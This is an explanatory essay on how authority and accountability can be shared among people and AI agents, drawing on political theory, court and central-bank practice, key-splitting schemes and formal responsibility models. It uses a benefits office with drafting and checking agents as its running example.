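# Sharing Authority and Accountability Among People and AI Agents

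## What is accountability, and why do many participants make it harder?

Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Political scientists call that body a forum; courts, boards, regulators and voters can all serve as one. Authority is the recognised power to decide or act within stated limits. Constitutions, company statutes and professional codes are generally designed to make whoever holds authority answer to someone for how they use it. This is fairly simple when one official makes one decision. It gets harder as more people and organisations contribute, and harder still when some contributors are computer programs, because a program cannot be fined or voted out.

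An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems with little supervision. In an example from Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a chatbot can name the best train from Paris to London, while an agent also books the ticket. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal, as a landlord is the principal of the estate agent who lets the flat. Krook points out that an AI agent also involves a third party, its developer, whose safeguards and standing instructions apply to whatever the user asks for. Users therefore delegate authority to an agent that the developer also instructs.

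Suppose a drafting agent at a benefits office reads a claimant's file and proposes to stop a payment. A checking agent, which the office bought from another vendor, reviews the proposal. A caseworker then decides, and an appeals panel can reverse the decision. The office has not settled how the proposal, the review and the caseworker's opinion combine. An objection from the checking agent might block the stop, the caseworker might be free to ignore the objection, or agreement between any two of the three might be enough. If a payment stops by mistake and the claimant falls behind on rent, who is responsible?

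### Four senses of responsibility

Accountability has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four kinds of responsibility in 1968 (role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility), and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, complain that people debating AI rarely specify which one they mean. For decisions with many participants, it helps to separate having caused an outcome, having had a duty to prevent it, deserving blame for it, and being liable for it, which means being legally required to compensate for the harm or suffer a penalty.

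In the benefits office, these senses of responsibility can easily apply to different parties. The drafting agent's proposal helped to cause the stop, but few people would say that the software deserves blame. The director had a duty to see that proposals were sound, though she never touched the file. A caseworker who skimmed the file may well deserve blame, while the office pays the arrears. Hart's remaining sense, capacity, is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, which anyone must have to deserve blame.

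The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility as such, and that focusing on who must pay leaves out who must answer. Someone may have to answer without being at fault. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) note that a society may designate someone as the accountable actor because of their wealth, position in the hierarchy or ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm. They still think that anyone who has caused harm through faulty action almost always qualifies as an accountable actor, and that anyone who has suffered such harm almost always deserves a place in the forum.

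### The relation step by step

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gave an influential account of this relation in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which asked whether the institutions of the European Union really lacked accountability. He complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and defined it narrowly enough to decide whether a given arrangement qualifies. Under his definition, an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can pose questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Arrangements that lack one of these elements are often useful, but people mistake them for accountability.

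There must first be an actor, whether a person or an organisation. Without one the claimant has a grievance and nowhere to take it.

Accountability also requires a specific forum to which the actor answers. If an office publishes every statistic about its decisions but reports to nobody, it is transparent without being accountable. Bovens regards transparency as only a precondition of accountability, since publication does not ensure that any specific body will scrutinise the material. The forum need not be the actor's principal. Ministers answer to the parliament that delegated power to them, but courts and professional tribunals judge people they did not appoint. The appeals panel is a forum of this second type.

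The actor must owe the forum an explanation, because an actor who volunteers one can choose what to leave out. The explanation must also include reasons. Bovens counts accountability as only one form of control, since a manager can control staff through orders and budgets without anyone having to justify anything. Sometimes the reasons are not available. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes private contractors who ran digital welfare systems for American states and could not, or would not, disclose why the systems had made mistakes. Systems of AI agents may make this worse. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, identified six kinds of record needed to reconstruct a decision and compared which of them four types of decision system can supply. Rule-based software supplied five by design, and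 systems of AI agents supplied none. He devised the scheme and the scoring himself and did not test them on working systems, so the score of zero suggests a possible problem but does not measure it.

A forum that cannot ask questions hears only the account it is given. Suppose the caseworker sends the panel a tidy statement of reasons written by the drafting agent. The panel would have to question her to learn whether she had read the file. Solozobov concedes that his proposed records would not settle this, because a log entry looks the same whether a human reviewer thought hard or just clicked through.

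The ten-member American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published a 567-page report in July 2004, but it declined to judge the individuals who had taken the key decisions. One co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), finds that choice understandable but argues that an analysis omitting individual responsibility is a poor guide for future decision-makers.

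Scholars disagree about whether accountability must involve consequences, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in his definition because he thinks it separates being held to account from handing over information. He avoids the word "sanction", since ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. An audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to pressure the minister. A veto (the power to stop a decision without the power to make it alone) also counts as a consequence if the forum holds it. The appeals panel's power to reverse a decision is a consequence of this kind. The claimant needs this power most, although a reversal may restore the payment without penalizing anyone at the office.

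### Many hands

In large organisations, it can be hard to identify an actor, the first of these elements. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. Bovens adds that the people involved also change over time. They join a committee, follow its existing rules, add a few of their own and leave before the results come in, so that an organisation's conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

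A forum in this position can still choose whom to hold accountable, and Bovens describes four ways to do so. It can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, which avoids having to trace individuals. It can summon the person at the top and let that person deal with subordinates. It can hold any member answerable for everything the organisation did, or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most adequate morally. He doubts that collective guilt suits anything larger than a cabinet, and gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where a director who ordered secret accounts and a statistician who merely processed data do not deserve the same treatment. But judging people by their contributions also requires the most evidence, which is scarce when many people are involved.

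Thompson thinks that forums give up on individuals too soon. He holds a person morally responsible for an outcome if the person's act or omission was a cause of it and the person acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The usual test of cause asks whether the outcome would have happened without the act. In organisations, that test invites the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true. But if the excuse clears one official, it clears the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Nor does he excuse an executive for failing to foresee a specific error if she should have known that errors of that kind were probable, as a director who allows caseworkers two minutes per file should. He admits, however, that even after a forum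 has traced every individual fault, the harm may exceed what those faults add up to.

Computers make further excuses possible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in 1996 and restates them in a paper with Cooper and colleagues. The first is the problem of many hands. Second, developers can treat errors as "bugs", an unavoidable part of software and so nobody's fault. Third, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Fourth, companies can own software but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what it does. The mistaken stop in the benefits office could involve all four barriers, with two vendors, two sets of contract terms and a caseworker who says that the system flagged the file. Krook notes that even a single agent has several hands behind it, because its behaviour depends on the developer's instructions, the user's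 request and whatever it takes in from tools and other agents.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In the problem of many hands, there may be a culprit whom nobody can identify. In diffusion of responsibility, several participants are responsible at once and each can point to the others. In a responsibility gap, harm occurs but no participant meets the conditions for being responsible, so even a perfect investigation would not find a responsible party. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004 for machines that learn. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that neither makers nor users can predict or control a machine that changes its behaviour through experience. Society must then either do without such machines or accept harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

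Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The second is a gap in moral accountability, which arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, like a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system she does not understand. The third is a gap in public accountability, which arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, which arises when engineers, managers or users do not see their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Learning machines are only one source of these gaps. Bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before learning machines existed, and outsourcing can make an explanation as hard to get as an opaque model can.

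People may blame someone for a failure even when no one is properly to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of a crash, the nearest human in an automated system often absorbs the blame for a failure they could not control. A commentary on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that this person also does the steady corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit. For example, a caseworker who catches nearly every bad proposal from a drafting agent makes the agent look reliable, but she is the obvious person to blame if she misses one.

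Some philosophers doubt that AI has created any special gap. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) class Peter Königs as a deflationist, someone who thinks existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. They place Daniel Tigard nearer the middle, as a proponent of forward-looking, corrective responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain the deflationary argument in more detail, drawing on a 2016 paper by Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being at fault, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. On this argument, AI deserves the same treatment if it lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person to a minimum, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible.

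Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are tolerable. They object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while it is disputed whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. Their objection has merit. More simply, the deflationary argument does not resolve the problem because it addresses only blame. Even if no reasonable precaution would have caught the error in the claimant's file, and nobody is culpable, the claimant still needs to know why the money stopped and needs somebody with the power to restart it. A forum can require an office to provide both, even if the office did nothing wrong.

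### Two failures and their cures

A shared decision can go wrong because nobody answers for the result, or because one participant has power and answers to nobody. Both happen in digital administration. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on Zouridis and colleagues (2019), who found that as public agencies automated their decisions, discretion moved from the caseworkers who met citizens to the software experts and data analysts who designed the systems, and whose work the public and the courts seldom see. The vendor of the drafting agent may change the outcome for thousands of claimants by lowering the score at which a file counts as suspicious, but no one from the vendor will appear before the appeals panel.

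The traditional remedy for unchecked power, which Bovens traces to Locke, Montesquieu and the American Federalists, is to set up other institutions to limit it. But every new institution is another participant that the others can blame, and it may also be another overseer they must answer to. Bovens describes agencies that answer to several forums at once, all with different criteria, and he acknowledges that such arrangements can accumulate until they do more harm than good.

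The opposite remedy is to make one person answer for everything. If the benefits office abolishes the second agent and has the director sign every stop, the claimant knows whom to call, but nobody inside the office can check the director's power. If the director also lacks real control over the drafting agent, the director becomes the new crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions someone else or the agent controlled.

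Thompson proposes appointing overseers with the specific task of watching how an organisation is built and changing it, or recommending changes, before it fails. If they neglected that task, a later forum would know whom to blame. He concedes the irony that this "requires creating more hands", though their duties would be more precisely defined. Overseers need both independence and knowledge, which conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually learned about it from friends inside it. An overseer who relies too heavily on those friends risks capture, the control of an overseeing body by those it is meant to oversee. An overseer who depends on nobody, and who can switch off either agent in the benefits office at will, needs a forum to hold her accountable.

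## How have courts, committees and split offices kept power answerable?

An overseer with too much power is an old problem. Constitutions, courts, central banks and computer-security procedures each split power among several holders in a different way. Some of these arrangements make it easier to find out who is responsible, and others make it harder.

### The case for dividing power

Montesquieu, a French judge and political writer, made the classic case for separation of powers, which means having different bodies make rules, carry them out and judge disputes. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he observed that people with power tend to extend it until they meet a limit. He argued that a ruler who both makes and enforces the laws can pass tyrannical laws and carry them out tyrannically. A judge who also makes the law has arbitrary control over the citizen's life and liberty, and a judge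 who commands the executive's force can act as an oppressor.

Critics of the draft American constitution of 1787 cited Montesquieu against it, because the draft gave the president a veto over bills and the Senate a say in appointments. James Madison answered them in number 47 of *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Hamilton and Jay in favour of ratification. He agreed that gathering all the powers in the same hands is the very definition of tyranny, but he read Montesquieu as objecting only when one body holds the whole power of two departments. Montesquieu's model was Britain, where the king could refuse bills and the House of Lords heard appeals.

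In Federalist No. 51, Madison explained how to keep the departments of government apart without relying on anyone's virtue. Members of one department should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and each department needs both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. He considered elections the main control on government and called the internal divisions "auxiliary precautions". His design relies both on giving the departments different jobs and on letting them block one another.

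### Hamilton's objection

Alexander Hamilton, Madison's co-author, thought that deliberation among many suited a legislature but not an executive. In *Federalist 70*, published in March 1788, he argued against two then-popular arrangements: an executive of two or more equals, and a single executive who needs the consent of a council. *Federalist 70* notes that only New York and New Jersey had entrusted the executive wholly to one man. Hamilton found little guidance in history, but what he found weighed against dividing the executive. The Achaeans of ancient Greece tried two praetors and then abolished one, and quarrels between Rome's consuls repeatedly harmed the republic.

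Hamilton favored a single executive partly because one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group does. He also argued that when a plural executive fails, its members accuse each other, and the public cannot tell whom to blame. A president with a council, for example, will say that the council overruled him, while the council will blame him. Hamilton distinguished censure from legal punishment and thought censure mattered more in an elected office, because officials more often prove unworthy of trust than break the law. In his view, sharing the office makes both harder, weakens the restraint of public opinion, and reduces the public's chance of discovering who misbehaved.

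He also responded to readers who pointed to the British king's council. British law did not hold the king answerable for his government, so somebody had to answer in his place. He argued that an American president would be personally answerable, and that a council would help him avoid responsibility.

Hamilton's objection describes diffusion of responsibility, two centuries before anyone applied the idea to software. But his contrast between the branches is too sharp, because a law that needs the votes of Congress and the president's signature is also a joint act, and when a budget fails each side blames the other. His objection therefore applies wherever several people control one decision, and the separation of powers creates many such decisions.

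### When does a second body help the voters?

Two centuries later, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) used a formal model in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* to work out when dividing power helps. They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract, which assigns the authority to make decisions but cannot specify those decisions in advance. This leaves officials room to abuse their power, and elections only partly restrain them.

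As a simplified example, suppose that a government collects 100 a year and its ruler can pocket some or all of it. Voters can punish him only by refusing to re-elect him. He values each year's takings at four fifths of the previous year's, so taking 20 every year is worth 20 + 16 + 12.8 + …, or 100 in total. If the voters tolerate less than 20 a year, he does better by taking the whole 100 at once and losing office, so they must put up with losing 20 a year. In general, if the ruler discounts the next year by a factor δ, the voters must tolerate losing a share 1 − δ of revenue.

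Suppose two bodies can now draw on the same 100 without each other's consent. The voters allow each body an amount *s* per year. A body that keeps to its allowance earns 5*s* over time. A body that raids the fund gets 100 − *s* if the other takes only its allowance. Keeping to the allowance is worthwhile only if 5*s* is at least 100 − *s*, so the voters must set *s* at about 16.7. They now lose 33.3 a year instead of 20. If each body expects the other to raid the fund, neither has much reason to hold back.

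The result changes if both bodies must consent and their interests conflict. Suppose the executive proposes the total that officials may spend, and the legislature, if it approves the total, then divides it. The executive knows that the legislature would keep nearly all of a large fund. If the executive's own share of a raid would be only 5, an allowance of 1 a year is enough to make it refuse to propose such a fund, since 1 a year is also worth 5 over time. The legislature then has no large fund to raid, and the voters lose far less than 20.

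Persson and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that checks work by setting the two bodies' interests against each other while requiring them to agree. They also find that checks help reveal information, because a legislature that would lose money to the executive's inflated estimate has a reason to expose it. But their companion paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), warns that separation can harm voters if it creates a "common pool" problem, as in the second case above.

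The conflict of interest also has to last. If the legislature can credibly promise the executive half of the proceeds, both will sign and the second signature protects nobody. In an earlier version of the companion paper, Persson and colleagues discuss this risk of collusion in parliamentary systems, where the executive depends on a majority in the legislature. The benefits office could create the same risk by paying both vendors by the number of files closed. Both would then gain from closing files, and the checking agent's approval would no longer be a real check.

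Voters often do not defend checks on power, even though those checks are supposed to serve them. Forteza and Pereyra (2017) studied why electorates in Latin America supported leaders who weakened checks. Hugo Chávez won 72 percent in a 1999 Venezuelan plebiscite that created a single-chamber legislature and moved legislative powers to the executive. Similar reforms won 64 percent in Ecuador in 2008 and 61 percent in Bolivia in 2009. Voters may have been misled, but they could also have had a reason. A president who can extract little from office is cheaper for a rich lobby to bribe, so a poor majority may prefer a president with fewer checks. The simple model cannot capture this because it does not include a lobby.

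Mutual vetoes can also stop a government from acting. The legal scholar Ackerman, in *The New Separation of Powers*, argues against exporting the American separation of powers. A president and an assembly can each claim a mandate from the voters and block the other, and a long deadlock gives one of them an excuse to rule alone. He prefers a parliament limited by a constitutional court and other specialised bodies.

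### Do voters punish failure less where power is shared?

Political scientists have tested Hamilton's claim with election results. Governments usually gain votes when the economy does well and lose them when it does badly, which is called economic voting. Early comparisons between countries found that the effect was inconsistent. In 1993, G. Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten proposed that the inconsistency was due to differences in what they called clarity of responsibility. They counted conditions that reduce it, including coalition or minority government, weak party discipline, and opposition control of a second chamber or of committee chairs. Economic performance affected the government's vote considerably where responsibility was clear, and much less where it was not.

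Britain, with its single-party cabinets and strong economic voting, fits this account. So does Italy, where coalitions are normal and economic voting is weak. Denmark fits it badly, because economic voting appears to be strong there even though coalitions and minority governments are common.

Later researchers kept Powell and Whitten's idea but questioned their measure, which relied mostly on lasting institutional features. A country can go from a one-party majority to a quarrelling coalition without changing its constitution. A follow-up, *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, therefore built an index that adds medium- and short-term factors to the lasting ones. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, point out that almost all of this research splits elections into groups with clear and unclear responsibility and analyses each separately.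 Small groups make it hard to tell an effect of institutions from chance.

The usual index, which scholars designed with Europe in mind, is also not ideal for Latin America, according to *Economic Voting in Latin America* (2018), which covers presidential elections in 18 countries. Institutions still had a powerful effect on the economic vote there, but through rules particular to the region.

On balance, the evidence supports the direction of the effect Hamilton predicted more firmly than any particular size. It is also less damning than it looks, because a junior partner in a coalition has less control over the economy, so voters who blame it less may be judging it correctly. And if voters use the economy to judge competence, they learn little about any one party from a bad year under a five-party government. Where power is shared, voters need better information about who did what, and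 an election result cannot supply it.

### How courts keep a panel answerable

Appeals courts show that a group can share a decision without hiding each member's part in it. The federal courts of appeals in the United States usually decide cases in panels of three judges, by majority vote. Hamilton worried about this sort of joint control, but a reader of the published decision can normally see what each judge did.

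Courts keep judges answerable largely through signed reasons. One judge writes the majority's opinion under her own name, and the others join it or write separately. A judge who joins adopts the reasoning as well as the result, which makes it harder to decide the next similar case differently without explanation. Thomas Jefferson disliked the Supreme Court's practice of issuing one opinion for the whole court because he thought it concealed "the silent acquiescence of lazy or timid associates". He wanted each justice to give reasons in turn. His complaint applies fully to the orders that courts still issue without signatures or reasons.

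A dissent separates the judges who disagreed from those who prevailed. It also proves that the majority had heard the objection, so they cannot later plead ignorance. Dissenters do not have a veto, and the decision binds the parties anyway. (How much responsibility a single voter bears for a result that would have passed without her is a separate puzzle.)

Recusal means stepping aside from a case in which one has a personal stake. Its weakness is that judges often decide for themselves whether to step aside. The head of the Massey coal company spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to West Virginia's highest court while the company was preparing to appeal against a $50 million verdict. Benjamin refused to recuse himself and joined a 3–2 majority in the company's favour. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Constitution had required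 him to do so.

The losing side in a case can appeal to a higher court, which can overturn the decision, but judges do not normally pay damages for their mistakes. Higher courts review questions of law closely but tend to defer to the trial court on the facts, because they did not hear the witnesses. An error of fact can therefore survive several rounds of review. Similarly, a benefits panel that only checks whether the caseworker applied the right rule would miss a wrong date in a claimant's file.

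The Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment, publishes no dissents and keeps its votes secret. Member governments nominate its judges for renewable six-year terms, so if votes were public, a government could decline to renew a judge who had ruled against it. Secrecy protects judges from that pressure, but it also prevents those who should hold them to account from seeing how each judge voted.

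### Committees that publish and committees that speak as one

Central banks face the same choice when a committee sets interest rates. The Bank of England publishes how each member voted. The European Central Bank (ECB) presents its decision as the whole council's, partly to shield the governors of national central banks from pressure at home. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports that, as of 2014, the US Federal Reserve released minutes and transcripts of its meetings, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the ECB released neither and explained its decisions at a press conference.

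An accident at the Federal Reserve allowed researchers to study how publishing a committee's discussions affects the committee. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the target for American interest rates. All nineteen members join the discussion, and twelve vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and the members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts of the recordings had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to future meetings, with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

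Hansen and colleagues compared meetings from the four years before the change with meetings from the four years after to test two rival predictions. Members who know that outsiders will read their words might prepare better, which economists call the discipline effect. They might also avoid standing out, which is the conformity effect. The researchers measured both by counting words, questions and numbers, and by using an algorithm that groups words into forty topics to track what each member talked about. They separated the first part of each meeting, in which members present their prepared views of the economy, from the second, in which members respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates.

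Debate became more formal after 1993. In the policy discussion, members spoke about 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. Their use of numbers rose by 45 percent in that discussion and by 53 percent in the discussion of the economy.

Other things also changed around 1993, so a simple before-and-after comparison could mislead. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings, expecting people who were still building their reputations to care more about being watched. The table shows the change for a newcomer relative to a colleague with twenty more years in the Federal Reserve system, as a percentage of the average before publication.

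| Part of the meeting | Measure | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Numbers used | +48% |
| State of the economy | Share of talk on data topics | +24% |
| Policy discussion | Statements made | −34% |
| Policy discussion | Questions asked | −52% |
| Policy discussion | Numbers used | +78% |
| Policy discussion | Estimated probability of not dissenting | +3.5% |

Both predictions were right, but for different parts of the meeting. Newcomers were better prepared and covered a wider range of topics when they described the economy. They asked fewer questions and agreed more once the chairman had stated his position.

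To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence by checking whether the topics one member raised later turned up in what others said. After publication, newcomers gained influence over what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting, by 1.6 to 12.4 percent depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that discipline probably outweighed conformity. A placebo test, which pretended the change had happened in October 1990, produced almost no significant effects.

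The finding on dissent is less robust than the findings on questions and numbers. It comes from a statistical estimate of who was likely to dissent, and it was no longer significant when the researchers used seventy topics instead of forty. A hand-coded record of actual dissents also showed no significant difference between newcomers and veterans. Influence over the topics of conversation does not necessarily lead to good policy, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

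The study also doesn't settle whether committees should publish votes. The FOMC's formal votes were near-unanimous, and members expressed their disagreement in discussion. The change in 1993 was that they learned these discussions would become public. The Bank of England later adopted a compromise that fits the results. Its rate-setters debate freely on the first day and read prepared statements on the second. In August 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years and keeping the first day private. Members can therefore think aloud, but each must still give a reasoned position under their own name. The risk is that members make the real decision on the first day and the second becomes a performance.

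### Two-person rules and split keys

Some organisations use a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to perform a single act together. In American missile crews, for example, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Separation of duties divides the steps of a process among different people. In an accounts department, the employee who orders goods does not approve the payment, and a colleague checks the bank statement. A thief then needs an accomplice or has to fool someone who sees only the next step.

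If everyone must consent, one absence halts the work. A *k*-of-*n* scheme instead gives keys to *n* people and lets any *k* of them act. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a secret number this way. In a 2-of-*n* scheme, a straight line crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the secret, while one point is consistent with every possible secret. For larger *k*, a curve of degree *k* − 1 replaces the line.

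The choice of *k* sets two risks. Any *k* dishonest holders can misuse the key, and any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can block its use by refusing or disappearing. In a 3-of-7 scheme, three holders are enough to use the key and five are enough to block it. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the seven are corrupt is about 2.6 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single keyholder. This benefit shrinks if the holders share an employer, a friend or a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

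The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, uses such a scheme to protect a signing key. The naming system translates names into numeric addresses. Digital signatures, linked in a chain, let computers detect a forged copy of its topmost directory, the root zone. ICANN holds the key at the top of this chain in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, and at least three must take part before the device can sign anything. They carry the metal keys to deposit boxes that contain smart cards. The boxes are inside a safe that only ICANN staff can open, so neither the volunteers nor the staff can proceed alone.

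About four times a year, the participants meet for a ceremony. An administrator follows a written script line by line while witnesses note any departure from it, and ICANN streams the event and publishes the records. A k-of-n scheme alone doesn't require anyone to explain anything. It shows that three cards were present, but not whether their holders understood what they were authorising. The script and recording allow outsiders to question what was done. The officers certify only that the signing was done properly and have no say over which names go into the directory.

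The pandemic tested the arrangement in April 2020, when officers could not travel to the ceremony. Several sent their keys to ICANN staff, who carried out the signing while the officers watched remotely. The participants also signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three, which reduced the need to meet again soon. The internet kept working, but for a while ICANN's own employees held keys that the scheme was designed to keep from them. ICANN's openness about the change limited the damage to trust, but a less prominent organisation could make the same exception and never restore the rule.

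### ICANN's many masters

ICANN controls its signing key far more tidily than others have controlled ICANN. The public administration scholar Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, argues that people agree accountability is desirable partly because they mean different things by it. He distinguishes five:

- transparency, or whether an organisation reveals the facts of its performance;
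- liability, or whether it faces consequences;
- controllability, or whether it does what its principal wants;
- responsibility, or whether it follows the rules;
- responsiveness, or whether it meets the needs and demands of those it serves.

An organisation can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on another. In its early years ICANN worked under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, while other governments, domain-name companies and internet users also expected it to listen to them. It was controllable because it did what the US government wanted, but other governments saw it as unresponsive. In 2000 it let internet users elect five of its directors, but it dropped the elections within a few years. Koppell calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which an organisation tries to satisfy every kind of demand, swings between them and ends up pleasing nobody.

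An agent with several masters can also have more freedom than an agent with one. Each master may assume that another is monitoring the agent, and the agent can side with whichever master suits it. American agencies sometimes gain freedom this way when Congress and the White House make conflicting demands.

Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc*, argues that no one had real power to hold ICANN to account. A private corporation normally answers to its members or shareholders, to competitors who can take its customers, or to regulators and courts. Mueller argues that none of these applied to ICANN, which had responded to criticism by adding comment periods, reviews and other chances to take part. This seems at first to contradict Koppell's view that ICANN had too many masters.

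The two accounts are consistent if one distinguishes making demands from imposing consequences. Many groups could question ICANN and expect a reply, but few could do anything if the reply was poor. By Bovens's definition, most of them were an audience rather than a forum. When the American government gave up its oversight role in 2016, ICANN's new bylaws let community groups impose consequences by removing directors and rejecting budgets, but enough of the groups must overcome their differences and agree before they can use these powers.

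### The devices compared

These devices put the power to act, the power to stop an act and the duty to explain in different hands.

| Device | Who can act | Who can stop the act | Who must explain | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single executive | One officeholder | Nobody inside the office | The officeholder | Misuse meets no internal check |
| Two bodies that must both consent | Both together | Either body | Both, to the voters | Deadlock, collusion or mutual blame |
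| Two bodies that can each act alone | Either body | Neither | Each, for its own share | Both overdraw the common pool |
| Court panel | A majority of the judges | A higher court | The judges who sign | Unsigned orders, refusal to recuse, no appeal from the last court |
| Committee with a published record | A majority, often behind a strong chair | A majority that votes no | Each member | Newcomers conform, or real debate moves off the record |
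| Committee that speaks as one | The committee | A majority that votes no | Its president or spokesperson | Outsiders cannot judge any one member |
| Two-person rule | Both people together | Either person | Nobody, unless another rule requires it | Collusion, or one person defers to the other |
| Separation of duties | Each person, for one step | Whoever controls the next step | Each person, for that step | Collusion, or one person takes over several steps |
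| k-of-n keys | Any *k* holders | Any *n* − *k* + 1 holders | Nobody, unless a ceremony or log adds the duty | *k* holders collude, or too few are available |
| One body with many masters | The body itself | Only a master with a veto | The body, to all of them | Demands conflict, and each master leaves the monitoring to others |

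## When several parties decide together, who is responsible for the result?

Even a complete record of a shared decision may not show who is responsible for it. Suppose the benefits office has stopped a payment by mistake, and an investigator knows who approved what, in what order and with what information. She still needs a rule for deciding from those facts who is responsible. Logicians and computer scientists have stated several such rules precisely enough to prove which decision procedures always leave somebody responsible.

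### Who could have prevented it?

Many of these rules start from the idea that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use this idea to define counterfactual responsibility. A party is counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented it whatever the other parties did. The party can be a person, an organisation or an AI agent, although they think responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should, for now, probably pass to its owner and manufacturer.

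They illustrate the definition with an accident that happened to Naumov's uncle. He braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind him hit his car. He broke his neck but recovered. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could no longer prevent the collision, while the uncle could have prevented it by driving on. By the definition, only the uncle is responsible.

Many people would blame the lorry driver for following too closely. If the model included his earlier choice of distance, he would be responsible too, so the verdict depends on which choices the model includes. Counterfactual responsibility also differs from blame, since braking at a yellow light is normally the right thing to do. Jiang and Naumov quote the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1969 wording of the principle, but Frankfurt was arguing against it. He imagined a man who freely does something that a hidden observer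 would otherwise have forced him to do. The man seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

### Two approvals to act, two approvals to refrain

Jiang and Naumov borrow an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern in which two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both factories pollute it. If both do, each could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, which is known as diffusion of responsibility.

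Their clemency example has the opposite problem. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support his petition. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that he was innocent. Neither had a sure way to prevent the execution, because each needed the other's support. Neither is therefore counterfactually responsible, and there is a responsibility gap.

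The benefits office could create either problem by requiring two approvals, say from a caseworker and a supervisor. If stopping a payment takes both approvals, either approver could have prevented a wrongful stop by refusing. If *continuing* a payment takes both approvals, as it might in a yearly eligibility review, and both approvers refuse, neither could have continued the payment alone. The claimant loses the same money either way, but only under the first rule can she complain that a particular approver could have prevented it.

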